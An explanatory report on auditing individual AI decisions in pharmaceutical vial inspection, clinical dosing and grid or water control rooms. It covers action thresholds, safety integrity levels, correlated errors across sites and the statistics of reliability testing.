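# Auditing AI decisions in pharmaceuticals, healthcare and critical infrastructure

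## What does it mean to audit an AI decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort medicines on production lines, suggest treatments to doctors and advise the engineers who run power and water networks. Auditing one of their decisions means examining a particular output, using evidence about the system's input, the output itself and what people did with it. A "decision" here is any output that directly triggers an action or gives an operator a recommendation to act on. The operator may be a clinician, a quality reviewer or a control-room engineer. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw a similar boundary and point out that European data protection law is narrower because it applies its higher standards only to solely automated decisions. A dose suggestion that a doctor reviews and approves would fall outside that category.

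Auditing came to AI from older fields such as finance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. Financial auditors have settled tools and training for this, which AI auditors mostly still lack.

### Whole systems and single decisions

Most of what people call AI auditing concerns whole systems. A system audit examines how the organisation that develops and supplies the system (the provider) built and tested it, how the organisation that uses it (the deployer) governs it, and how the system performs over many cases. Schwarz, for instance, applied a catalogue of audit criteria to a system that detects the early onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

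A decision audit starts with a single case, such as one vial, one prescription or one instruction during a night shift, rather than with the system as a whole. Verma and colleagues recount a well-known criminal justice case that shows the difference. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. This finding about rates does not identify which individual scores were wrong, and defendants could not check their own because the company kept the formula secret.

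The same gap exists in any system with a good test record. If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, about one output in a thousand is wrong, and the percentage doesn't identify which one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep records that support review "both of individual decisions and of the process as a whole".

System audits and decision audits also require different access. An outsider can often probe a system without permission by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs, but auditing a particular decision, such as last Tuesday's dose recommendation, requires help from whoever holds the record of it. Internal auditors usually have access to that record, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

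### Auditability and its neighbours

Auditability is the capacity of an AI system, and of the processes around it, to undergo this kind of independent evaluation. A system has or lacks this capacity before an audit begins. Verma and colleagues list six properties that contribute to it, taken from Li and Goel's (2024) systematic review, *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*: traceability, accessibility, reproducibility, transparency, understandability and explainability. An auditor needs to trace an output back to its origins, obtain the relevant material, repeat the computation, and understand the findings.

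Transparency and explainability are on that list as ingredients of auditability, though writers often treat them as synonyms for it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability is about making the system's workings understandable to people. Even if a provider publishes its code and every parameter of its model, nobody can audit yesterday's decision if the input wasn't stored. With complete records, an auditor can check a good deal even when the model is opaque.

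Monitoring means watching a system continuously while it runs. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft guideline on AI in drug manufacturing from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, includes regular checks on whether a model's performance has changed and whether incoming data still resemble the data it was meant for. An audit needs more independence than monitoring does, and auditors may question the monitoring results used as evidence.

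More information is not always better. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", where people never think to record the organisational choices around a model, but they also warn that the volume or form of a disclosure can hide what matters. A hospital that hands an investigator four million unsorted log entries, for example, has explained very little.

Auditability also does not guarantee that a decision was right. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) uses the term to refer to properties that help a reviewer, "not to a guarantee of correctness". One of those properties is that a reviewer can rerun an evaluation from stored material. For a single decision, the equivalent is replay, which means running the same model version on the same recorded input to see whether it gives the same output. It can do so even when the decision was wrong.

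### Vials, doses and control rooms

Three examples will recur, and they differ in who acts on the output and in how long an error can stay hidden.

The first is a vision system that accepts or rejects drug vials. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021), manufacturers must inspect every container of an injectable drug and reject any with visible particles, which have caused infections and emboli (blockages in blood vessels). Trained people have traditionally done this by eye. Models that learn from images are gradually taking on the work, as *A Multi-Parameter Inspection Platform for Transparent Packaging Containers* describes for glass ampoules. In the running example, a camera photographs each vial, a model classifies the image, and a mechanical gate removes the rejects. No person looks at most of the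 vials. A quality reviewer sees totals for the batch and decides whether to release it.

Wrongly rejecting a vial wastes it, but wrongly accepting one can send a cracked or contaminated vial to a patient, and later checks are not designed to find every such vial. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (Mahler, Folzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers often follow the full inspection with a spot check on a sample, using a quality limit for each class of defect. The paper's example limits are 0.040 per cent for critical defects, such as a crack that threatens sterility, and 0.65 per cent for major ones. A spot check can show that a batch is acceptable overall and still miss a bad vial outside the sample.

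Discovery may then take months. On 3 September 2026, American Regent recalled three lots of epinephrine, an emergency drug, after customers complained of leaking and cracked vials, according to FDA's *American Regent, Inc. Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of Three Lots of Epinephrine* (2026). The lots had been on the US market since as early as September 2025, Pharmacy Times (2026) reported, and the company's investigation found glass among the particles inside the vials. The case shows how slow discovery can be, whether or not AI inspected the vials. Sometimes no injury alerts anyone to the defect. When Par Health recalled 46 lots of six injectable drugs in November 2026, it had received no reports of adverse events, although the FDA saw a reasonable probability of life-threatening harm from particles in the drugs, according to Newsroom America's *Par Health Recalls 46 Lots of Six Injectable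 Drugs Over Particulate Matter* (2026).

The second example is a tool that recommends a treatment or a dose. It uses facts such as the patient's weight, kidney function and test results, and a clinician accepts, changes or ignores its recommendation. Too high a dose can poison the patient, and some overdoses become obvious within minutes, for example through a sudden fall in blood pressure. If an antibiotic dose is too low, the infection may get worse, but infections can also worsen for other reasons, so staff may never connect the patient's decline with the recommendation.

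The third is a system that advises a control-room engineer, who might be balancing a regional grid or maintaining pressure in a water network. The system reads sensor data and proposes a step, such as starting a pump, disconnecting some customers to protect the rest, or leaving an alarm for the morning. Bad advice can damage equipment or cut off supply. The screens may show the result within seconds if the engineer carries out a faulty switching instruction, but an error such as advising the engineer to ignore a slowly failing transformer becomes visible when the transformer fails.

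The delay matters to an auditor because evidence may be lost and the same fault may affect other decisions in the meantime.

### Why there is no rule to read

If a programmer had written the vial inspector by hand, the code would contain a rule such as "reject if a dark spot is wider than a tenth of a millimetre". An auditor could read the rule, ask an expert whether the limit is right, and check that the program had applied it.

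A learned model contains no such line. The PIC/S draft covers models that acquired their function through training "rather than being explicitly programmed". In training, developers supply thousands of images labelled with the correct answers. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, to reduce the error. The finished behaviour comes from all these numbers acting together, so an auditor who opens the file will usually find no single number that stands for "crack" or "air bubble".

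Some of the rules around the model are still written down. Suppose the model gives each vial a score *s* between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a defect is more likely, and the system rejects the vial when *s* ≥ *t*. A person chose the threshold *t*, and an auditor can ask who chose it and why. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* recommends keeping thresholds outside the model's parameters and recording them as policy, for this kind of reason. If *t* is 0.30, a vial that scores 0.29 passes. An auditor can fully inspect the step from 0.29 to "accept", but no document contains the reason the image scored 0.29 and not 0.60.

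How much an auditor can learn by rerunning a model depends on whether the model is static or adaptive. A static model has frozen parameters. An adaptive model (called "dynamic" in the PIC/S draft) keeps learning in use, so the version that made a decision in March may no longer exist in June unless somebody saved a copy. Adaptive systems can also change quickly. Verma and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016.

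A model can also be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs, or probabilistic, meaning that they might not. Even a deterministic model may give a different output if the input changes slightly. A second photograph of the same vial under slightly different light is a new input, so replaying the decision requires the original image, not just the original vial.

Large language models (LLMs) learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. They are often static but usually probabilistic, because they choose their words partly at random, so the same question about the same patient can produce two different answers. Verma and colleagues add that when a model is proprietary, outside auditors cannot see its training data and can test it only within limits the provider sets.

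The PIC/S draft allows only models that are both static and deterministic for critical uses in drug manufacturing, which rules out LLMs. This may change, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing LLMs and other generative AI. The EMA held an expert workshop on the question in the summer of 2026, and the text was still a draft in early November.

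AI agents raise a further difficulty because they carry out a series of steps, using software tools with limited human direction. In a report on agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) stress that agents act directly on their surroundings and that their long chains of action are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The vial inspector makes one classification per image, but an agent that manages a prescription might open the patient's file, search a drug database, run a calculation and place the order. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the wrong dose, and the final output alone won't show where the mistake occurred.

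### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor may want to establish four things about a decision: what happened, whether the decision was correct, why the system produced it, and who was responsible. Each requires different evidence, and establishing one does not necessarily establish another.

To reconstruct what happened, the auditor needs the input, the model version, the output and the operator's response. All of these should be in the decision record, which is the stored data about that one case.

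Correctness is harder to establish. An inspector can sometimes examine the same vial again, but Mahler and colleagues stress that detection by eye is probabilistic and varies with the lighting, the viewing time and the inspector's training. Manufacturers also disagree about how serious a visible particle is. In a survey of 13 companies that they cite, 38 per cent classed every visible particle as a critical defect, 38 per cent classed every one as major, and 23 per cent divided particles between the two. The correctness of a dose is harder still to judge, because a patient receives one dose and nobody observes how she would have fared on another. Since patients can recover after a bad recommendation or die after a good one, the auditor has to judge the recommendation by what was knowable when it was made.

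Cobbe and colleagues base their framework on English administrative law, under which courts generally review whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Public bodies don't even have a general duty to give reasons. This limit is sensible for judges, who aren't experts in housing or immigration, but reviewing the process is not enough for medicines, because a flawless procedure can still produce the wrong dose.

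Asking why a model produced an output can mean two things that are easily confused. It can mean asking which features of the input pushed the output one way or the other. Feature attribution methods answer this by giving each input a share of the responsibility, though whether that answer is good evidence is a separate question. It can also mean asking what made the model what it is, including its training data and the purpose somebody chose for it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin with these outside factors, where an explanation of the model's workings won't reveal them.

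Several people usually share responsibility for an AI decision. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish the managers who commission a system, the developers who build it and the users who apply it. They also note that under administrative law an official may take advice but may not hand over a decision entirely, a principle that applies well to AI. An operator who signs every recommendation with no means of checking it comes close to handing over the decision. With AI agents, even the basic facts of responsibility can be unclear, so Bengio and colleagues treat traceable identity (which agent acted, and on whose behalf) as a principle separate from auditability (what it did) and legibility (why it did it). Meeting all three principles does not guarantee that the agent's answers are correct.

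A case from drug manufacturing shows how much the answers to this question can differ. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), describes a European company that built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from normal procedure in a plant. The tool proposed a risk level based on a description of each incident, and the quality team approved each proposal. Every proposal looked reasonable. Then a periodic review sorted several months of classifications by site and found that one site had no deviations classified as high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The site's reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the model associated with serious events, so the model rated all its deviations low or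 medium, including some that should have been high.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and it doesn't count the misclassified cases, but it is enough to show that a quality team can approve wrong classifications. The company could establish what had happened, because it could list the classifications and knew that its quality team had approved them. The errors came from the choice of training data, which nobody could have discovered by reading a single incident report. As for responsibility, the quality team had given its approval, but the decision to use the tool at a site it had not been trained for was more consequential. The company began to require a formal assessment for that step only after the review, which suggests that nobody had properly taken responsibility for the decision before.

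A decision audit of a single deviation might still have caught the error if someone who knew packaging had classified the incident themselves before seeing the tool's proposal.

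## How do grave consequences change the reliability that is acceptable?

No system that sorts vials or suggests doses is right every time, so someone has to decide how often it may make each kind of error. The usual measure, accuracy (the share of outputs that are correct), is a poor guide when faults are rare and one kind of error is much worse than the other.

If 100 vials in a run of 100,000 are contaminated, an inspection system that accepts every vial is 99.9 per cent accurate, even though it misses all 100. A system that catches 95 of them but also throws away 500 good vials makes 505 errors, so its accuracy is lower, at about 99.5 per cent.

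Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking models by accuracy amounts to assuming that false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 measures and found that accuracy can also favour a model with wrong probabilities over one with the right ones, unless the threshold for acting is 50 per cent or equals the share of patients who have the disease.

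### The action threshold

It is better to start from the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a fault is real, *B* the net benefit of acting when it is, and *C* the cost of acting needlessly. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Moving every *p* to the left gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. The action threshold is therefore

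*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat. *B* is a net figure because acting has drawbacks even when the fault is real, such as the side effects of a drug the patient needs.

If rejecting a good vial does 1 unit of harm and stopping a contaminated one prevents 1,000 units, then *p*\* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and the system should reject a vial even when it is 99.8 per cent likely to be fine. The manufacturer is then willing to lose up to 1,000 good vials to stop one contaminated one. In the run of 100,000, the errors of the system that caught 95 contaminated vials do 5 × 1,000 + 500 × 1 = 5,500 units of harm, against 100,000 units for the system that accepted everything.

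How suspicious an image must look before the system rejects a vial depends on how common contamination is. If one vial in 10,000 is contaminated, an image that raises the odds of contamination tenfold is enough to reject the vial. If one in 500 is contaminated, the average vial already has a 0.2 per cent chance of contamination, which is above the threshold, so the system should accept only vials whose images provide evidence that they are clean.

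All this assumes that the model's score is a real probability. A model is calibrated if, among the vials it scores at 0.1 per cent, about one in a thousand is contaminated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the point with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change how well it ranks patients, so a common measure of performance would stay the same. But even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of calibration close to the threshold, which takes many vials when the threshold is 0.1 per cent.

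The same model needs different risk thresholds in different uses. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries named thresholds between 5 and 40 per cent for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. A surgeon who uses the 5 per cent threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer receives, while a surgeon who uses 40 per cent accepts up to three for every two.

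The difference can be even larger when the actions differ. Suppose a model estimates that a transformer has a 3 per cent chance of failing this month, and catching a real failure is worth 100 units. Sending a crew to inspect it means a loss of 1 unit if nothing is wrong, so the threshold is 1/101, about 1 per cent, and the crew should go. Taking the transformer out of service would cut off a district, a loss of 50 units if nothing is wrong. That threshold is 50/150, about 33 per cent, so the engineer should leave the power on. The same score justifies an inspection but not a shutdown, so an auditor who knows only the score can't tell whether the decision was sound.

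The formula also gives the ratio of *B* to *C* implied by a threshold *t*, which is (1 − *t*)/*t*. If the vial inspector's score is a calibrated probability, the threshold of 0.30 from the earlier example implies that stopping a defective vial is only 2.3 times as important as avoiding the waste of a good one. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio for an injectable drug, and an auditor can calculate it without examining the model's internals.

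Developers can arrive at such settings innocently, by choosing the threshold that gives the best statistical score. Rousson and Zumbrunn found that, in data from 4,658 people in a long-running American heart study, the threshold with the best combined rate of correct positives and correct negatives was 0.306. For doctors whose weighing of harms gave a noticeably different threshold, using 0.306 soon became worse than treating everybody or nobody.

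Statistics cannot determine *B* and *C*. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the ratio between them as typically subjective, and it varies by clinician and by patient. Mahler and colleagues cite a survey in which manufacturers disagreed on whether a visible particle is a critical or a major defect, which was in effect a disagreement about *B*. A shortage can change *C*, because needlessly rejecting a vial may then leave a patient without a dose. An auditor can reasonably demand that someone with the right expertise choose the figures, write them down and revisit them when the system's use changes.

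### From consequences to a failure rate

The action threshold determines what to do with one output, but it doesn't limit how often people may get hurt. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems and railway signals set that limit using a method called functional safety. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

Engineers using this method start by estimating how often an accident would happen without the protection they are designing, then decide how often society would tolerate it. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the required risk reduction. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. To reduce this to one death about every 800 years, a safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 80, which means it can fail no more than one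 in 80 times it is needed.

IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as chemical works, uses the same levels and gives separate figures for functions that act only on demand and those that work continuously (IEC, 2003).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
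|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11 years of operation, and 10⁻⁹ means one in about 114,000 years. The FDA's "model risk" also rises with the consequences of a wrong decision, but it has no comparable scale of failure rates.

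A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, not to a single component. The function usually consists of a sensor, some logic and a final element such as a valve, and its chance of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. To meet SIL 2, the whole function must fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100. If an AI model in the function fails to detect 2 per cent of real emergencies, the function cannot meet that target, however reliable the valve is.

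Designers therefore rely on several independent layers of protection. IEC (2003), in its guidance on IEC 61511, lets a plant credit its ordinary control system with a risk reduction factor of less than 10, and an operator's response to an alarm with a factor of up to 10, unless they meet the full standard. HSE, the British safety regulator, similarly assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in every 10 times it is needed. With exceptional care over training and alarm design, once in 100 may be achievable. These figures suggest caution about relying on a person to catch an AI's mistakes.

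Suppose a pump fault in the water network would burst a main and kill someone about once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate one such death in 50,000 years. The company must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. An operator who responds to a pressure alarm provides a factor of 10. An automatic trip, which shuts the pump down without any AI, must provide the remaining factor of 500. It may therefore fail on no more than 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2. An AI system that advises on pumping doesn't count towards the reduction, because its bad advice may be what causes the emergency. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers this use of conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment.

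The layers must be independent, however. If the same AI system also decides which alarms reach the operator, one fault could both start the pump wrongly and hide the alarm, and the operator's factor of 10 reduction in risk would be lost. In an example from the IEC guidance, one protective system reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two identical systems reduce it by less than 3,300 × 3,300, or roughly 10 million, because they share technology, specifications and maintenance staff. IEC suggests pairing the system with a simpler one built from different parts, but even then the combined reduction is somewhat less than the product of their separate reductions.

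AI does not fit this scheme well. IEC distinguishes random failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which more than 60 per cent of the failures were built in before the system entered service. A learned model's errors are largely systematic. If its training images lacked a certain type of crack, the model may miss that type every time, and a spare copy of the model would miss it too.

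The standard is only now being extended to AI. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 2010 edition remains in force. Under the draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published under the same title, the new edition covers one class of AI software directly and a second only with extra requirements from a separate specification. It does not cover a third class, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs such software. An auditor who sees "SIL 2" in a supplier's brochure should therefore check whether it applies to the safety function or only to the hardware.

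### One model at a hundred sites

Systematic errors matter more when many organisations run the same model. Suppose 100 plants each receive one vial with the same unusual crack, and the human inspector at each plant has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing it. On average, one cracked vial gets through. The chance that none does is 37 per cent, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 13 million.

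Now suppose that all 100 plants use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it cannot recognise this kind of crack. The average is still one missed vial, but the worst case is very different because either every plant misses the crack or none does.

The difference matters because harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of errors. If one plant has to recall an antibiotic, others can make up the supply, but a hundred simultaneous recalls could leave hospitals without it. Discovery changes too. When inspectors err independently, the 99 plants that caught the crack can warn the other one. When they share a model that misses it, no plant disagrees with any other, and the first warning may come from a patient. (A shared model does have one advantage here, which is that a single correction can repair all hundred plants.)

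Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes one model's errors across institutions as perfectly correlated. In factories, perfect correlation is an upper limit, because the model's inputs vary with each plant's cameras and lighting.

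Measurements on language models give some idea of how little extra copies add. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had models forecast the answers to 50 questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters to which *N* such agents are equivalent is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

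where *ρ* is the correlation. For ten agents this comes to 1.4. Together the ten were right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone. These were forecasters and not vial inspectors, so the 0.68 doesn't carry over, but the formula does. Even at a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth fewer than four independent checkers.

Getting the second opinion from another supplier's system may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes to one another. An auditor therefore needs to see how often the two systems fail on the same cases, because having different suppliers is weak evidence that their errors differ.

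The example also simplifies the human side of the comparison. Inspectors learn from the same manuals and struggle with the same faint particles, so their errors are partly correlated too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independence looks like and on which models and cases one compares. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. But they mainly discuss hiring, where the worry is a rejected applicant, and do not settle what happens when every plant in a country lets the same defect through.

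### Must AI be better than the people it replaces?

Many people would accept an AI system that performs as well as the process it replaces. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 takes this position with its "no decrease" rule. The rule is appealing because patients are no worse off if errors become neither more frequent nor more serious, and a stricter rule would hold the system to a standard that existing staff don't meet.

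On the first day a Danish hospital used an AI tool to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, the tool misclassified the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll of the radiology department taken afterwards. The 44 staff members whose answers were analysed would accept an average error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans and 6.8 per cent from AI. The rate they would accept from AI was lower than human readers had achieved in earlier tests against experts, where humans had erred in 10 to 14 per cent of such cases and the tool in 13 per cent. The poll was informal and covered only one department, but it captures a common reaction.

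Parity is hard to establish because many organisations have never measured how often their staff are wrong, and because equal error rates may hide different kinds of error. Suppose human inspectors miss faint particles, while a model with the same overall error rate occasionally passes a vial with an obvious crack. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate this, and the action threshold suggests that they often shouldn't. A fair comparison weights each error by its consequences, so if missing a crack does ten times as much harm as missing a particle, equal error rates are not parity.

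Those who want AI to be more reliable than people point to the correlated errors described above, and to failures that experienced staff find strange. Colleagues know roughly when a tired inspector will slip and have built their checks around it, but they can't anticipate a model's failures in the same way. Accountability is also weaker. A clinician can explain herself, retrain or lose her licence, while a static model will keep making the same mistake. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. Two of them said this was partly because AI errors are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does comparatively limited damage.

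These are good reasons for caution, but they don't by themselves justify requiring a lower error rate. Halving the rate in the hundred-plant example still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance that every plant misses the crack. Using a different kind of check at each plant would reduce the risk more, as would introducing the model at a few plants first. Weak accountability likewise needs a different remedy, such as a named person with the power to stop the system. Not everyone shares the Swedish interviewees' instinct, either. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, participants cared most about the error rate and about having a second check. They cared little whether a human or a machine made the decision or did the checking.

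Refusing to use an AI tool can also harm patients. Suppose doctors make serious errors in 1 per cent of 100,000 prescriptions a year, and a dosing tool would reduce this to 0.6 per cent. Each year that a hospital group waits for a better tool, 400 patients suffer errors that this one could have prevented. Nobody investigates those cases as failures of AI policy, so they are easy to overlook. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether even a slightly less accurate tool might be acceptable if it frees scarce radiologists for harder work.

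The weak point in this argument is the figure of 0.6 per cent, which comes from tests. The people who urge caution doubt that tests reveal rare, shared flaws. The harm from waiting a year is also fairly predictable, whereas the harm from a flaw at every hospital might not be.

The action threshold also applies to the choice of whether to deploy the tool. Suppose the tool prevents 400 errors a year (*B*) if it is as good as it looks, but causes 3,600 extra errors (*C*) if it has a hidden flaw at every site. The hospital group should then deploy it only if it is more than 3,600/4,000, or 90 per cent, confident that there is no such flaw. If the group starts with a few hospitals and keeps its pharmacists' independent checks, a sound tool might prevent only 300 errors in the first year, but staff might find a flaw after 400 extra errors. The confidence the group needs then falls to 400/700, or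 57 per cent.

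## Can testing show that an AI system is reliable enough?

A few hundred test cases can show that a system fails less than 1% of the time. Stricter targets need far more cases, and a short calculation gives the number required.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a model failing at rate *p* would survive it at most 5 per cent of the time:

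(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. If the tester allows one failure, *n* rises to about 4.74/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures | Cases needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,400 |

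The 95 per cent means that a model that fails at rate *p* or worse would pass such a test at most one time in 20. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that this is radically different from a 95 per cent probability that the model is good enough.

Test cases must also be ones in which the failure could occur. The vial inspector's worst failure is to accept a cracked vial, so only cracked vials test for it. If one vial in 1,000 is cracked, collecting 299 cracked vials means running about 299,000 vials down the line. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30 million vials. A manufacturer can save time by cracking vials on purpose, but must then show that these cracks look like the ones that occur in production.

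The figures in the last column are valid only if the tester decided beforehand to allow a failure. A tester who plans for 299 cases but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure will pass a model with a 1 per cent failure rate 7.6 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. If the developer retrains the model after the failure, the result is a new model and the count of cases restarts at zero.

### What the calculation takes for granted

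The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, correctly labelled and drawn from the same mix as real use. All three assumptions are hard to meet with AI systems.

Testing a model on 30,000 photographs of 300 vials provides less evidence than testing it on 30,000 separate vials if its errors on photographs of the same vial are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 photographs of one vial provide about as much evidence as one photograph each of 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about five, separate vials. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that a very long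 run of successes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because the run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

A test set can match real use overall and still include too few cases from rare groups to show how reliable the system is for them. Suppose a dosing tool gets all 30,000 prescriptions in a test right, and 30 of them are for patients on dialysis. For those patients, the test rules out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. A tool that got one dialysis dose in 20 wrong would have a 21 per cent chance of getting all 30 right.

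The conditions in which a system is used also change. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that tests in one environment could not predict its reliability in another. The tool that underrated deviations at a packaging site could have passed any number of tests on reports from the sterile plant. Even a new lamp above the vials may make an earlier test result doubtful.

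The model may also have seen the test answers during training. A developer may put one photograph of a vial in the training data and another of the same vial in the test data, or split one patient's visits between the two. An outside auditor usually can't check for this in a proprietary LLM. Testing many versions can also produce a misleading pass, even without a leak. If a developer tries 20 versions that each fail 1 per cent of the time, and gives each its own 299-case test, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version passes with no failures. A report that mentions only that version doesn't show that it is reliable, which is one reason the draft Annex 22 has rules on test data.

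Errors in the labels used to score a test can make a model look worse or better than it is. If experts mislabel one case in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 cases. But a model trained on labels from the same experts may repeat their mistakes, and the test will then count those failures as successes.

Some decisions can't be labelled correct or incorrect from their outcomes alone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The same problem arises when an engineer takes a suspect transformer out of service, because nobody can observe whether it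 would have failed.

Salako and Muhammad also found that the evidence needed after a failure can depend on whether the log distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers. In one of their scenarios, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. A cautious assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one who lumps the types together needs roughly a thousandth as many. The first assessor needs more because a good system might almost never make this type of error, in which case a single occurrence counts heavily against the system. Auditors therefore have reason to ask for the two error counts separately.

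### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

For critical equipment on civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test says about a target like that. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

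When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, an auditor would need to have already watched the system run for 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working separately at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system may fail only once in 10⁹ ten-hour missions, running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

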